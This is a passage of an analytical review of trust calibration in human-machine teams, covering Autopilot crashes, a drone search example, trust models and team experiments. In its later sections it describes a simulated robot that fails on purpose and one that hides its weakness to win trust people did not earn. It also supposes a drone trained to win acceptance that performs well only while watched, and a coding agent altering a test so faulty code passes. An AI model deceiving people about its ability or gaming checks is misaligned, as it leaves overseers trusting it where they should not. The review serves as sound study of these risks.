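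Five days after the Tempe crash, a Tesla Model X using Autopilot left its lane in Mountain View, California, and hit the end of a highway barrier at about 71 mph, killing the driver. Autopilot steers and controls speed but requires the driver to watch the road. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) attributes the crash to Autopilot's steering and the driver's lack of response. It attributes that lack of response to overreliance on Autopilot and to distraction, probably by a phone game. The board also listed overreliance among the causes of three other Autopilot crashes between 2016 and 2019, two of them fatal.

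The problem persists in newer systems. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in 2024 in which Fords in hands-free mode hit stationary cars at more than 70 mph. Three people died, none of them the drivers of the Fords. The board found overreliance and distraction in both crashes, and alcohol and speeding as well in one.

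None of these cars was a teammate in Porter and colleagues' sense, because each carried out an assigned driving task and left the purpose of the trip to people. So if "especially critical" means that a single misjudgement does more damage in a team, the crashes show that the claim is wrong. A searcher who trusts the drone too much at night lowers the chance of success by 2.5 percentage points, whereas a driver who trusts a car too much can kill someone within seconds.

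### Relying too much and trusting too much

The crashes are better evidence about reliance than about trust. The NTSB defines overreliance as using an automated system without properly monitoring it, or using it where its designers did not intend it to work. This definition describes behavior, and people may stop monitoring a system because they are bored or distracted by a phone rather than because they trust it.

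The Mountain View driver seems to have known where Autopilot was weak. His family and a friend told investigators that it had steered towards the same wedge many times. Four days before he died, he texted that it had "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". Data from the car suggest that he corrected it within two seconds that day, and had done so once before in February. His trust at that spot may have been well calibrated, but that couldn't protect him while he wasn't looking.

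Crash totals are even weaker evidence about trust. Condon (2026), in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, reports that US regulators opened 46 special investigations in a decade into crashes involving Tesla's self-driving or driver-assistance technology, and that people died in more than a dozen of those crashes. One investigation involves a car that ran into a house in Katy, Texas, in June 2026 and killed a woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, but investigators found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

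Safe use of a standard autonomous system also depends less on the person judging its reliability accurately. A driver on Autopilot should watch the road whether the system makes a mistake once a day or once a year. Being too suspicious of it is tiring but seldom dangerous, unless the driver gives up a system that drives better than they do. A company can therefore target the behaviour it wants directly, with a second operator, a camera that tracks the driver's eyes, or brakes that work without the driver. These measures can fail, but they don't depend on the driver knowing how good the car is. Ford's camera system, for example, reset its timer whenever the driver glanced at the road, and it could not tell a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight.

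Calibrated trust might even make a supervisor less safe. The NTSB notes that the better an automated system is, the more likely its operator is to become complacent and miss a failure. A driver whose trust rose only as much as the car's reliability would still have to watch as closely as before, while finding fewer and fewer failures.

No fixed rule works best both day and night in the two-sector search, because always checking B loses 12.5 points by day and never checking it loses 2.5 by night. The searcher therefore has to know how good the drone is under the present conditions. This supports Porter and colleagues' claim much better than any comparison of how bad the outcomes can be. Mistakes with a standard autonomous system can be deadlier, but designers can guard against many of them without calibrating anyone's trust. Calibration is harder to do without in a team where the best division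 of work changes with the machine's ability.

### Whether the partners can talk it over

Teams can also correct misjudgements, which counts against the claim. Two partners who have misunderstood each other can find out by talking.

Armies have a procedure for this. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, describe two kinds of briefing that commanders hold around a mission. In a confirmation briefing, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent in their own words and outline their plan, so that the commander can correct any misunderstanding before it affects the mission. In a back briefing, they go through the plan in detail, including routes, timings and risks. A drone system could do something similar by reporting which sector it intends to search, why, and how likely it is to miss someone there.

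Showing people a machine's reasons can also make their compliance depend less on how much they trust it. Lyons and colleagues cite an experiment with software that suggested new routes for an uncrewed aircraft. People complied twice as often when they could see why it suggested a change. Their trust had been correlated with their compliance, but the correlation disappeared once they could see the reasons. This suggests that people who can judge a suggestion on its merits rely less on their general opinion of the machine. It doesn't show that they complied at the right times, since doubled compliance would be a bad result if half the suggestions were poor.

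Talking has limits even between people. Madison and colleagues describe the 2003 battle of Nasiriyah, in which US units relied on radio without face-to-face briefings and misunderstood one another, and an American aircraft attacked a Marine unit by mistake. Machines have a further limit because they can report only the problems they detect. Autopilot did not alert the Mountain View driver as it steered out of the lane, because its processing did not flag the manoeuvre as an error. Conversation also takes time, and Tempe allowed at most a few seconds for it.

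The remedy also depends partly on trust. If the drone system reports at dusk that its detection rate has dropped to 30%, a searcher who believes the report will search B again and gain 2.5 points. If it reports at dawn that the rate is back up to 90%, the searcher can gain 12.5 points by returning to A, but only if they believe the report. A searcher who doubts the drone's ability to detect has some reason to doubt its reports about that ability. Reports of poor performance may be easier to believe than reports of good performance, in which case these reports would correct over-trust more readily than under-trust, which is the more harmful error in this example.

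Calibrated trust is therefore "especially critical" in a team under fairly specific conditions. The person must have important work of their own that suffers when they check the machine's, the machine's ability must vary enough to change which choice is best, and the partners must be unable to correct mistaken trust before it does harm. Under these conditions, calibrated trust matters more than it does for a supervisor who is only told to keep watching. Over-trust is the more urgent danger when a lone supervisor guards against lethal failures with no backup, even though the machine is not a teammate.

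### Tools and teammates since 2020

The claim would have little practical importance if hardly any machines were teammates, and Porter and colleagues believed roughly that in 2020. They considered most systems to be tools and called effective true teaming "a far horizon". They reasoned that good teamwork depends on predicting what a partner will do. A machine could do this by modeling how its partner saw the situation and made decisions, or by exploring the shared problem exhaustively enough to learn what the partner would do. They thought exhaustive exploration was impossible in most work with people, and that the Department of Defense was not pursuing machines that could model their partners well enough.

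Tielman and colleagues, by contrast, say human-AI teamwork is "no longer a topic of the future". The disagreement is partly over what counts as a team. Their definition requires at least one person and one AI agent with a shared goal, distinct roles and some interdependence. It doesn't explicitly require the AI to change its decisions in response to what the person does, and they include decision-support algorithms among the systems they have in mind. The drone that simply searches B might meet this definition, although Porter and colleagues would call it a tool.

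Lyons and colleagues put more weight on how the person sees the machine, and regard the line between automation and autonomy as a matter of perception. They write that a pilot sets an autopilot much as one chooses a floor in a lift, but would recoil from flying a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone as wingman, because the pilot would have to believe that the drone would come to their aid. This may be the right approach for studying how people feel about machines. But whether a person's trust shapes the machine's decisions depends on whether the machine responds to the person, and a machine can seem like a partner without responding to anything its user does.

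AI agents of 2025 and 2026 are a good test of the 2020 forecast because they set their own sub-goals over long tasks. Coding agents are the best documented, and they easily meet the condition that the partners influence each other's situation, since the agent and the developer each change the program the other is working on.

Coding agents can also coordinate, in the minimal sense that Porter and colleagues require. An agent takes its partner's actions into account when it reads the developer's messages and the current state of the files before choosing its next step. If the developer has already fixed the login page, for example, the agent can move on to the next fault. But this applies only while the developer is active. An agent that works through the night on a single request has nobody to coordinate with, so during those hours it is a standard autonomous system, even if it was a teammate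 that afternoon.

The shared goal is the hardest condition to judge. Claude Code clearly makes executive decisions, because its users leave some of the planning to it. But planning doesn't establish a shared goal, since a tool can also break an assigned task into parts. The test is whether the agent departs from its assignment when the larger purpose requires it. Suppose a developer asks an agent to speed up a monthly report, and the agent discovers that nobody has opened the report for two years. A teammate would mention this before doing the work instead of just making the report faster, as a tool would. Similarly, an agent that altered a test so that faulty code passed would fail the developer's purpose even though it had technically completed the assignment.

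Usage logs don't show whether an agent shares the developer's goal or is only following the request. Developers most often interrupt Claude Code to supply missing context or corrections. An agent that shares the goal but lacks information could need these, and so could one that is only following the request. To find out which is true, someone would have to give agents assignments that conflict with an obvious larger purpose and see what they do.

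A coding agent in a live session therefore meets two of the three conditions, and meets the third at least whenever it puts the developer's purpose ahead of the literal request. This makes it unsafe to assume in software work that "most systems are tools". It also makes the predicted arrival of true teaming look too late, since the beginnings of it appeared within about five years. They came from language models that learned how people reason and act largely from human writing, which is neither of the routes that Porter and colleagues described.

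However, the forecast was about *effective* teaming, and mainly about military systems. In 2025, Madison and colleagues still listed effective human-machine teaming in military command as an unmet challenge for developers, and the commander's interfaces they described were notional. Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI pairs did worse on average than the better member alone, although most of the AI systems gave advice and would not count as teammates under the 2020 definition.

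Developers who work alongside an agent already face the two-sector problem. They still make most of the planning decisions, and rereading the agent's code leaves them less time for the plan. Checking everything could therefore harm the part of the work that depends most on them, just as re-searching B harms the search in A. Checking nothing is also risky, because Baumann and colleagues found extra security weaknesses where agents wrote nearly all the code. A sensible developer might check the code that handles passwords and leave the page layout to the agent. The usage studies did not measure how much a developer's own work suffers from checking too much, so the size of that loss is known only in invented examples.

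## How human and machine decisions act on each other through trust

Suppose the drone system reports a tent in the gully one morning. The searcher climbs down, finds a blue tarpaulin, and trusts the reports less. At noon the system reports that the woods are clear, but the searcher walks through them anyway, which leaves the ridge unsearched. Because the searcher is in the woods, the drone flies to the ridge, where gusts shake the camera and the system detects nobody. By evening the team hasn't found the hikers. After watching the drone search the ridge all afternoon without success, the searcher trusts the system even less and plans to recheck more ground the next day.

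If the searcher had trusted the drone system more, they would have skipped the woods and walked the ridge, and the system would have flown over the heath instead of the ridge. The system's choice of the ridge was a sensible executive decision, but it depended on how the searcher had reacted to a tarpaulin. The searcher's loss of trust that evening is the step that Porter and colleagues left out of their feedback loop. With it included, the loop runs from trust to the person's decision, the changed situation, the machine's decision, the result, and back to trust.

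People can easily misjudge how much to trust a machine after seeing its results, because their trust changes according to what they see, which can differ from how well the machine did. If a drone detects nobody on a ridge, for example, the searcher can't tell whether it missed the hikers or nobody was there.

### Three linked rules

The loop can be written as three rules, which adapt a model that Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built for a robot arm:

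- **Human policy:** h_t ~ π_H(x_t, T_t)
- **Machine policy:** m_t ~ π_M(x_t, h_t)
- **Trust update:** T_{t+1} ~ U(T_t, o_t)

The letter t numbers the steps in time. At step t, x_t is the situation, including where everyone is and which sectors remain, T_t is the person's trust, h_t is the person's decision, m_t is the machine's decision, and o_t is what the person sees of the result. The person decides by the rule π_H, the machine decides by the rule π_M, and trust changes by the rule U. The sign ~ means that a rule gives probabilities, because the same searcher won't always do the same thing in the same situation. Together, x_t, h_t and m_t determine the probability of each result and of each next situation, x_{t+1}.

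The threshold rule, which compares trust with self-confidence, is one simple version of π_H. Trust doesn't appear in the machine policy, but it still affects the machine's decision by influencing h_t and, through the person's earlier decisions, x_t.

In a standard autonomous system, the machine's policy depends on the person only through the assignment. There is still a feedback loop, because trust affects whether people use the machine, and the machine's results affect their trust. This happened with Lee's operators whenever a faulty controller led them to switch to manual control. In a team, the machine's own choices are also part of the loop.

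The loop stops if any step fails. Strict orders can keep a person's trust from affecting what they do, and good explanations may do the same, as in the route-planning experiment that Lyons and colleagues described. If nobody tells the searcher what the drone found, its results can't change the searcher's trust in it.

### How results change trust

A simple model of the trust update counts successes and failures. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, represent trust by a Beta distribution, a curve over the range from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers. If those numbers are A and B, the predicted trust is the mean of the curve:

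T = A / (A + B)

Each success adds a weight w_s to A, and each failure adds a weight w_f to B. The starting values of A and B represent the person's attitude before seeing the machine work.

For example, a person who starts with A = 3 and B = 2 has a trust of 0.6. If both weights are 1, a success raises it to 4/6, or 0.67, and a failure lowers it to 3/6, or 0.5. A person who starts with A = 30 and B = 20 also has a trust of 0.6, but one more result moves it by only about 0.01. The model therefore predicts that early results change trust the most and that trust becomes more stable with experience.

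If the machine always succeeds with probability r, trust settles at

r·w_s / (r·w_s + (1 − r)·w_f)

Trust settles at the machine's success rate, r, only when successes and failures carry equal weight. If a person counts failures double, their trust in a machine that succeeds 80% of the time settles at 0.67. On a scale where trust should match the success rate, they will still under-trust the machine however much experience they gain.

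Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who worked with four simulated drones. They steered the drones with a joystick while checking the drones' images for threats, with help from automatic alerts that were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. The participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model learned from a participant's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that, and predicted the rest with a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two older models had errors of 0.101 and 0.139, although Guo and Yang had to modify both to use the same data.

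The model didn't fit everyone. Some participants' trust swung up and down throughout, and four people almost always reported very low trust whatever the drones did. Guo and Yang also assume that the machine's ability stays constant and that the person learns at once whether it succeeded. Neither assumption holds in a search, since fog changes the drone's ability and a missed hiker may not turn up until the next day, if ever.

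### Whether failures count for more

Guo and Yang found that most participants weighted failures more heavily than successes, which agrees with the earlier studies they review. Chen and colleagues found that people who watched a robot arm gained trust when it succeeded and lost trust when it failed. A failure lowered trust more when trust was high, and a success raised it more when trust was low.

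Trust can change more after a failure than after a success even when people weigh the two equally. In the example that starts at 0.6, both weights are 1, but a failure lowers trust by 0.10 and a success raises it by 0.07. With equal weights, a failure always moves trust further than a success when trust is above 0.5, because failure is then the more surprising result. The fitted weights account for this, so they are better evidence of whether people weigh failures more heavily, but they come from only 39 people in sessions of about an hour.

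As a counterexample, de Visser, Momen and colleagues (2023) recall in *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* an earlier study of people working with uncrewed vehicles, in which trust grew with experience even though the robot made many mistakes. It's reasonably safe to say that when trust is already high, a failure usually hurts it more than a success helps. It's much less certain how much extra weight people give to failures, and whether they do so in every kind of work.

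One machine's failures can also reduce trust in another. De Visser and colleagues describe an experiment with four simulated drones in which some participants learned that one drone was unreliable. These participants checked the other three more often than participants who knew that all four were reliable, although those three never made a mistake. The model cannot represent this effect because it updates trust in a machine only from that machine's own results.

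### Two levels of trust that are both correct

In a team, the machine's success rate can depend on how much the person trusts it. Suppose, using invented figures, that the drone system succeeds 90% of the time when the searcher passes on clues such as boot prints, and 60% of the time otherwise. The searcher sees every result, weighs successes and failures equally, and passes on clues only while their trust is at least 0.75.

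A searcher who starts out trusting the system will usually keep sharing clues with it and see it succeed nine times in ten, so their trust will settle near 0.9. A sceptical searcher will withhold clues and see it succeed six times in ten, so their trust will settle near 0.6. Each searcher's trust matches the success rate they see, so both are perfectly calibrated and neither has a reason to change, even though the trusting searcher's team does far better with an identical machine.

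Calibration is therefore a weaker goal for a team than for a machine whose ability doesn't depend on its user. Only one level of trust is correct for such a machine, but there may be several when ability depends on trust. A tester who measures only the gap between trust and performance would approve of both searchers.

### Giving up on a good machine

In another constructed example, the person sees the machine's results only when they rely on it, and they rely on it only while their trust is at least 0.6. They start with a Beta(3,2) belief (A = 3 and B = 2), so their trust starts at 0.6. Both weights are 1. The machine succeeds 80% of the time, so anyone who knew this would rely on it.

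| Results so far | Belief | Trust | Still relies? | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | Beta(3,3) | 0.50 | No | 20% |
| Success, then failure | Beta(4,3) | 0.57 | No | 16% |
| Success, then success | Beta(5,2) | 0.71 | Yes | 64% |

In 36% of identical pairs, the person stops relying on the machine within two missions. These people never learn that the machine is good because they stop looking at its results. A later run of failures can still end reliance in the remaining pairs, which brings the total to about 43%. If failures counted double, a failure on any of the first three missions would be enough to end reliance, and 49% of people would stop by the third mission.

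If the machine instead succeeds only 40% of the time, the same rule makes 84% of people stop using it within two missions, and everyone stop eventually. People who keep using a bad machine therefore find out that it is bad, while people who stop using a good one get no evidence to correct their low opinion of it. But use corrects over-trust only if people can see the machine's failures, and a searcher who skips a sector that the drone wrongly cleared won't see the mistake.

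Chen and colleagues' data fit the assumption that people learn little about a machine when they don't rely on it. When participants took over the robot's job, their trust stayed about the same or fell slightly. Some people do try again with a machine they don't yet trust, which would let some of the 36% recover. The example would also apply to a machine used only as a tool. But in a team, a partner who has stopped relying on the machine also moves differently and shares less, so the machine then makes different choices from its identical copies.

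### Trust over the course of a flight

The example keeps the person's threshold at 0.6, but test flights suggest that thresholds change. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, reviewed about 200 hours of data from a two-seat aeroplane that could fly with or without a pilot on board. The Canadian company Ribbit fitted the aeroplane with an autopilot that could taxi, take off, cruise and land, and tested it between 2021 and 2023. Two test pilots and three engineers later used the recordings to estimate how much they had trusted the autopilot at each moment, and how much trust they had needed to leave it in control.

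They put the required trust very low during taxiing, when the aeroplane was slow and the risk small. The required trust rose during take-off, and the pilots kept a hand over the switch that would disengage the autopilot. It fell again once the aeroplane was high enough to recover from a stall or an engine failure, and was highest during landing. Actual trust changed more slowly, growing over long stretches of cruise in which the autopilot held its course more precisely and gave a smoother ride than the pilot did.

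A pilot can therefore take over without having lost any trust. During one taxi test, the pilot took the controls after growing impatient with the autopilot's gentle acceleration and braking. The pilot's trust had hardly changed, but the threshold had risen above it. Pilots also accepted larger and faster test movements when they were flying than when the autopilot was, even though they knew it had finer control.

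This is weak evidence about cause and effect. Nobody recorded trust during the flights, and the five people partly inferred it afterwards from their own behaviour, including how often they had disengaged the autopilot. A drop in trust inferred from a disengagement can't explain that disengagement. Five of the paper's seven authors also worked for Ribbit. The autopilot flew tests that people had planned, which makes it closer to a tool than a teammate by Porter and colleagues' definition. Still, the flights give a good reason to record the threshold as well as trust, since a change in either can alter what a person does.

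### Machines that take trust into account

A designer can also make the machine's policy depend directly on the person's trust. The machine can't observe trust directly, but it can estimate it from what the person does. Chen and colleagues did this with a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a method for choosing a series of actions when part of the situation is hidden. In their trust-POMDP, the hidden part is the person's trust on a scale from 1 to 7. The machine keeps a probability for each trust level, updates those probabilities as it observes more, and chooses the actions with the best expected total result over time.

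The robot had to clear three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time it reached for an object, the person could take the object or stay put and let the robot try. The team scored points as follows, and the last row shows how confident in the robot a person must be for staying put to have the higher expected score.

| | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
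| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Confidence needed | Above 0% | Above 67% | Above 75% |

If q is the chance of success that the person expects, letting the robot try the glass is worth 3q − 9(1 − q) points, which is positive only when q is above 0.75. The model assumes that q rises with trust, and that people are more likely to stay put the more points they expect. Chen and colleagues fitted it to the choices and trust ratings of 222 people who watched videos of the robot online. The model predicted people's choices slightly better than one that ignored trust, with a log-likelihood of −153.4 compared with −156.4. But it has at least three more parameters, and a common penalty for extra parameters would cancel almost all of the gain.

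Chen and colleagues compared their trust-POMDP robot with a *myopic* robot, which ignored trust and went for the most valuable object first. The myopic robot reached for the glass before people had seen what it could do, and many of them stopped it. The trust-POMDP robot began with the bottles and left the glass until last.

Both robots succeeded whenever people let them act. In an online experiment with 201 participants, people working with the trust-POMDP robot intervened 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass than people working with the other robot. In a laboratory experiment with a real robot and 20 participants, nobody stopped the trust-POMDP robot from taking the can, and people intervened 71% less often for the glass. The trust-POMDP teams scored significantly more points in both experiments.

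Average trust did not differ significantly between the two robots, which is surprising if the better robot worked by building trust. Chen and colleagues suggest that the myopic robot's early success with the glass greatly raised trust among people who allowed it, which made up for the more frequent interventions. The timing of trust may also have mattered more than the amount, since the trust-POMDP robot reached for the glass after people had watched it handle other objects, while the myopic robot reached for it first.

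*Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) applies a similar model to a robot that plans its route through a workspace. In that model, trust depends on both how the robot handles each incident and whether the person takes over.

### Why more trust can mean a worse result

Chen and colleagues then simulated a robot that would drop the glass nine times out of ten. They also gave the robot the option of failing on purpose and cut the reward for a bottle to 0.3 points. Letting this robot try the glass is worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points on average, whereas stepping in loses no points, so the team now does better if the person doesn't trust the robot with the glass.

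The robot that aimed for the most points reached for the can first, to find out how much the person trusted it. If the person let it try, the robot then dropped the bottles deliberately, so that the person would be more likely to step in when it reached for the glass. Dropping all three bottles gives up at most 0.9 points, so it raises the robot's expected score if it makes the person more than about 12 percentage points less likely to leave the glass to the robot. If the person stopped it from taking the can, the robot assumed their trust was already low and didn't fail on purpose.

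Chen and colleagues compared this with a robot that maximised trust. Over 10,000 simulated runs each, the robot that maximised points averaged −1.36 and the one that maximised trust averaged −1.65. Trust helps the team only on tasks the robot does well, so a robot that always tries to increase trust will sometimes be allowed to do tasks it does badly. The difference comes from simulated people, and nobody tested the deliberate failures on real people.

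Dropping bottles is also an odd way to calibrate trust, because it leads the person to believe the robot is bad with bottles when it is good with them. Their overall trust falls to a level that suits the glass but is wrong for everything else on the table. This is unavoidable in the model because it represents trust as a single number, a limitation that Chen and colleagues acknowledge. A robot that could speak, unlike theirs, might simply warn the person about the glass.

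### Mutual adaptation and unearned trust

When a machine adapts to a person, the person also adapts to the machine. De Visser and colleagues call the goal *mutually adaptive trust calibration*, in which both continually adjust their beliefs, attitudes and behaviour towards each other to improve trust and performance. In their model, each partner also trusts the other to some degree. For example, if a drone system lowers its estimate of the searcher's reliability in the dark, it might fly again over ground the searcher has already walked. The three rules would then need a fourth to describe how the machine's trust in the person changes.

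Over time, the partners build up what de Visser and colleagues call *relationship equity*, the running balance of good and bad effects each has had on the other. Some calibration is passive, as each partner watches the other and revises its expectations. Some is active, and de Visser and colleagues point out that a partner that knows about the process may try to help or hamper it. The studies they describe cover parts of this model, but none follows a person and a machine as they adapt to each other.

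A machine that can influence trust may learn to win trust it hasn't earned. The trust-maximising robot in Chen and colleagues' simulation did something close to this. It reached for the glass first, partly because people were most likely to step in at that point and so would not see it fail. It then gained trust with the easier objects. Nobody had programmed it to hide its weakness, but doing so helped it maximise trust.

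Something similar could happen in a search if developers trained the drone system to maximise how often searchers accept its reports. The system might learn to fly over the heath while the searcher is checking its work and leave the woods for later. After a long run of accurate reports, the searcher would come to trust it in the woods too, where it misses half the people.

Earned and unearned trust can look the same to the person. A robot that clears three bottles and a can before reaching for the glass will produce the same trust whether it is excellent with glasses or drops nine out of ten. Whether it has a reason to seek unearned trust depends on how its designers score it. A robot that loses nine points for every broken glass has no reason to seek trust with glasses unless it can handle them, while one that gains points from approval or continued use has a reason to seek trust on every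 task, regardless of its ability. Chen and colleagues assumed that people wouldn't expect a robot to deceive them, which would make such a strategy more effective.

### Whether trust made the aircraft teams better

The experiments closest to real teamwork used a simulated ground station for a remotely piloted aircraft. A navigator planned the route, a photographer took pictures of targets, and a pilot flew the aircraft. They communicated by text. Participants believed the pilot was a computer program, but it was an experimenter in another room who followed a script and used a restricted vocabulary.

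In *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, McNeese, Demir and colleagues put 22 teams through ten 40-minute missions over two days. During the missions, displays failed and the pilot misunderstood messages, and in the last one a simulated cyberattack sent the aircraft towards enemy territory. Participants answered 25 questions about trust after the fourth and tenth missions. McNeese and colleagues concluded that low-performing teams trusted the pilot less than medium- and high-performing teams did.

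The detailed results support this only weakly. Averaged over all the questions, trust did not differ significantly between the three groups. Among the questions about the pilot, only the one about whether people would tell it about their own mistakes showed a significant difference, which was between the low- and medium-performing teams. The high-performing teams fell between those two groups. McNeese and colleagues also excluded two teams that scored well but overcame few failures, which removed some of the cases where the measures of performance disagreed.

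Trust in the pilot fell from 4.09 to 3.54 on a five-point scale between the two days, in both high- and low-performing teams. In a later article on this work, *Trust and Team Performance in Human–Autonomy Teaming*, McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2021) therefore conclude that trust may change over time regardless of how well the team performs.

Demir, McNeese and colleagues (2021) analysed the same 22 teams differently in *Exploration of Teammate Trust and Interaction Dynamics in Human-Autonomy Teaming*. Trust in the pilot accounted for 12% of the variation in how often teams recovered from the pilot's errors, but it did not predict how often they recovered from display failures. The link is modest, and it looks more certain than it is because the analysis treated repeated answers from the same people and teams as independent.

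Even a strong link would not show that trust improved performance. After every mission, participants saw their team's score next to the average of earlier teams. Members of low-scoring teams therefore knew they had done badly before they were asked about trust, and they may have blamed the pilot. Communication skill could also explain both trust and performance, because people who communicate well might get better results and find the pilot easier to work with. McNeese and colleagues do not settle whether trust affects performance or the reverse.

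Trust and team performance don't always rise together. Demir and colleagues found that trust was higher in teams whose members' messages were more closely coupled in time, but these teams recovered from the pilot's errors less often. They also cite an earlier study of simulated aircraft teams in which trust and reliance on the pilot declined in high-performing teams and stayed roughly constant in low-performing ones. The high-performing teams may have noticed sooner that the pilot kept making mistakes.

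In *Teamness and Trust in AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, Cohen, Mancenido and colleagues (2023) expect the way a team works together to affect trust, and trust to affect how the team works together next time. They also warn against inferring trust from a team's behaviour, since a person may go along with a joint decision for social reasons. If they are right that trust and teamwork affect each other, we would expect trust and performance to be correlated, but the correlation would not show how strong each effect is.

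Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) came closest to a causal test in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, where they tried to change trust and then measured performance. They split 30 new teams equally among three kinds of training. *Calibration training* warned teams that the pilot was still in development and prone to malfunctions, and let them experience a malfunction. In *coordination training*, the pilot sent and requested information early to encourage its teammates to do the same. The remaining ten teams had standard training.

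After five missions, the teams with calibration training agreed more strongly than the others with the statement "I trusted the pilot". Their trust had held steady despite the pilot's errors. But these teams were no better than the standard teams at overcoming those errors or photographing targets quickly. The teams with coordination training were better than the standard teams at both, although they ended up trusting the pilot less than the calibration teams did.

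So a change in trust did not improve performance, and performance improved without a matching rise in trust. This is limited evidence against the idea that trust drove the results in these missions. With ten teams in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The groups also did not differ on a longer trust questionnaire, so the training may have changed trust less than the ratings of the single statement suggest. Steady trust in a pilot that keeps making mistakes isn't necessarily calibrated either, and nobody compared the ratings with how dependable the pilot was.

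The task also left teammates few choices that trust could affect. Only the pilot could fly the aircraft, so teammates who doubted the pilot could either keep sending messages or give up. Johnson and colleagues suggest that calibrated trust might matter more where people have another way to complete the task. The searcher does, because they can always walk a sector on foot.

Because a script controlled the pilot, these experiments show more about how people react to a machine than about how the machine's choices respond to them. Chen and colleagues' robot, by contrast, chose which object to take next, an executive decision about a sub-goal, partly from its estimate of the person's trust. But its designers had deliberately built trust into its policy. None of these experiments tested the case Porter and colleagues had in mind, in which trust changes the goals of a machine that has no representation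 of trust.

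## How calibration is measured and how trust can be corrected

The experiments with aircraft teams measured trust with ratings, but a rating alone can't show whether trust is calibrated. Nobody knows, for example, which rating out of 7 would suit a drone that spots 90% of people.

### Questionnaires

The most widely used questionnaire is the Trust in Automation Scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate 12 statements about a system from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven are positive, such as "The system is dependable" and "I can trust the system".

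The scale became popular despite doubts about how its creators built it. Expert reviewers for George Mason University's database of human-robot interaction scales point out that Jian and colleagues tested single words and then turned them into statements, and that it is unclear whether they tested the statements. *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) found that the scale skews towards positive ratings and that at least 100 reports had used it unaltered. A tester who uses it could therefore mistake the questionnaire's bias for over-trust.

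It did better in later tests. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes two studies in which 540 people read about AI systems such as a self-driving car. They gave much higher ratings to systems that performed well or acted with integrity, and their ratings predicted whether they intended to use the system. But the participants only read about the systems, so the studies can't show whether the ratings predict what people do.

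Wojton, Porter and colleagues (2020) introduced the Institute for Defense Analyses' own questionnaire, the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST). Four of its nine statements concern understanding, such as "I understand the system's limitations". The other five concern performance, such as "The system performs consistently" and "I am rarely surprised by how the system responds". Measuring understanding matters because people who don't know where a machine fails can't adjust their trust to it. But a total score can mislead, because someone who knows exactly how badly a drone performs in fog will agree with the statements about understanding and reject those about performance, and may get the same total as someone who is mildly positive about everything.

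In *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, Porter and Fealing (2022) tested whether TOAST scores match real choices. They had 294 people online sort bullets from empty casings, either by hand or with a simulated assistant called Helper, which was right 90% of the time for half of them and 60% for the rest. The scores reflected poor performance, falling after the first phase among people with the 60% Helper but not among those with the 90% Helper. In the last phase, people chose between Helper and manual sorting for four objects at a time, with penalties from 1 to 100 points for each mistake. Their final TOAST scores barely correlated (−0.03) with how strongly the size of the penalty affected their choices.

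This result is disappointing for the scale, but the comparison was a poor test of it. How steeply a person's choices change with the penalty is different from how much they rely on Helper. The penalties also came in random order, so two people who lost faith in Helper at the same moment could have been facing very different penalties.

Questionnaires written for a specific setting can fail too. In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) wrote one for soldiers who use armed robots, partly because general scales miss what matters in battle. It compared the machine with a "battle buddy" in tasks such as covering fire. When the researchers analysed which answers went together, some positive questions about trust ran in the opposite direction from the one expected, and they concluded that this version may not measure trust clearly.

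Even a good trust score needs something to compare it with. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, reviewed 96 studies that tried to calibrate people's trust. The most common method was to check whether people trusted a more reliable machine more than a less reliable one. Suppose users rate their trust at 6 out of 7 for a drone that spots 90% of people, and at 5 for one that spots 30%. The order is right, but they probably over-trust the second drone, which this method would miss. Correlating trust with reliability has a similar weakness, because trust can rise and fall with reliability but by too much or too little.

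Other researchers define the ideal behaviour in advance and measure how far people depart from it. This method distinguishes relying too much from relying too little, but it measures reliance, which can differ from trust.

### Counting right and wrong reliance

The simplest behavioural measures ignore whether the machine was right:

- **Agreement fraction** = decisions that match the machine's ÷ all decisions
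- **Switch fraction** = switches to the machine's answer ÷ initial disagreements
- **Weight of advice** = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (machine's estimate − first estimate)

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes weight of advice as the measure for answers on a continuous scale. If a searcher guesses that the hikers are 2 km away, the drone system says 4 km and the searcher settles on 3 km, the weight is 0.5 because the searcher moved halfway toward the system's answer. The weight doesn't show whether the advice helped. It is 0.5 whether the hikers are 3 km away, which makes the final answer correct, or 2 km away, which means the searcher abandoned a correct guess. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) makes the same objection to using agreement as a measure, since it doesn't show when people were right or how the advice influenced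 them.

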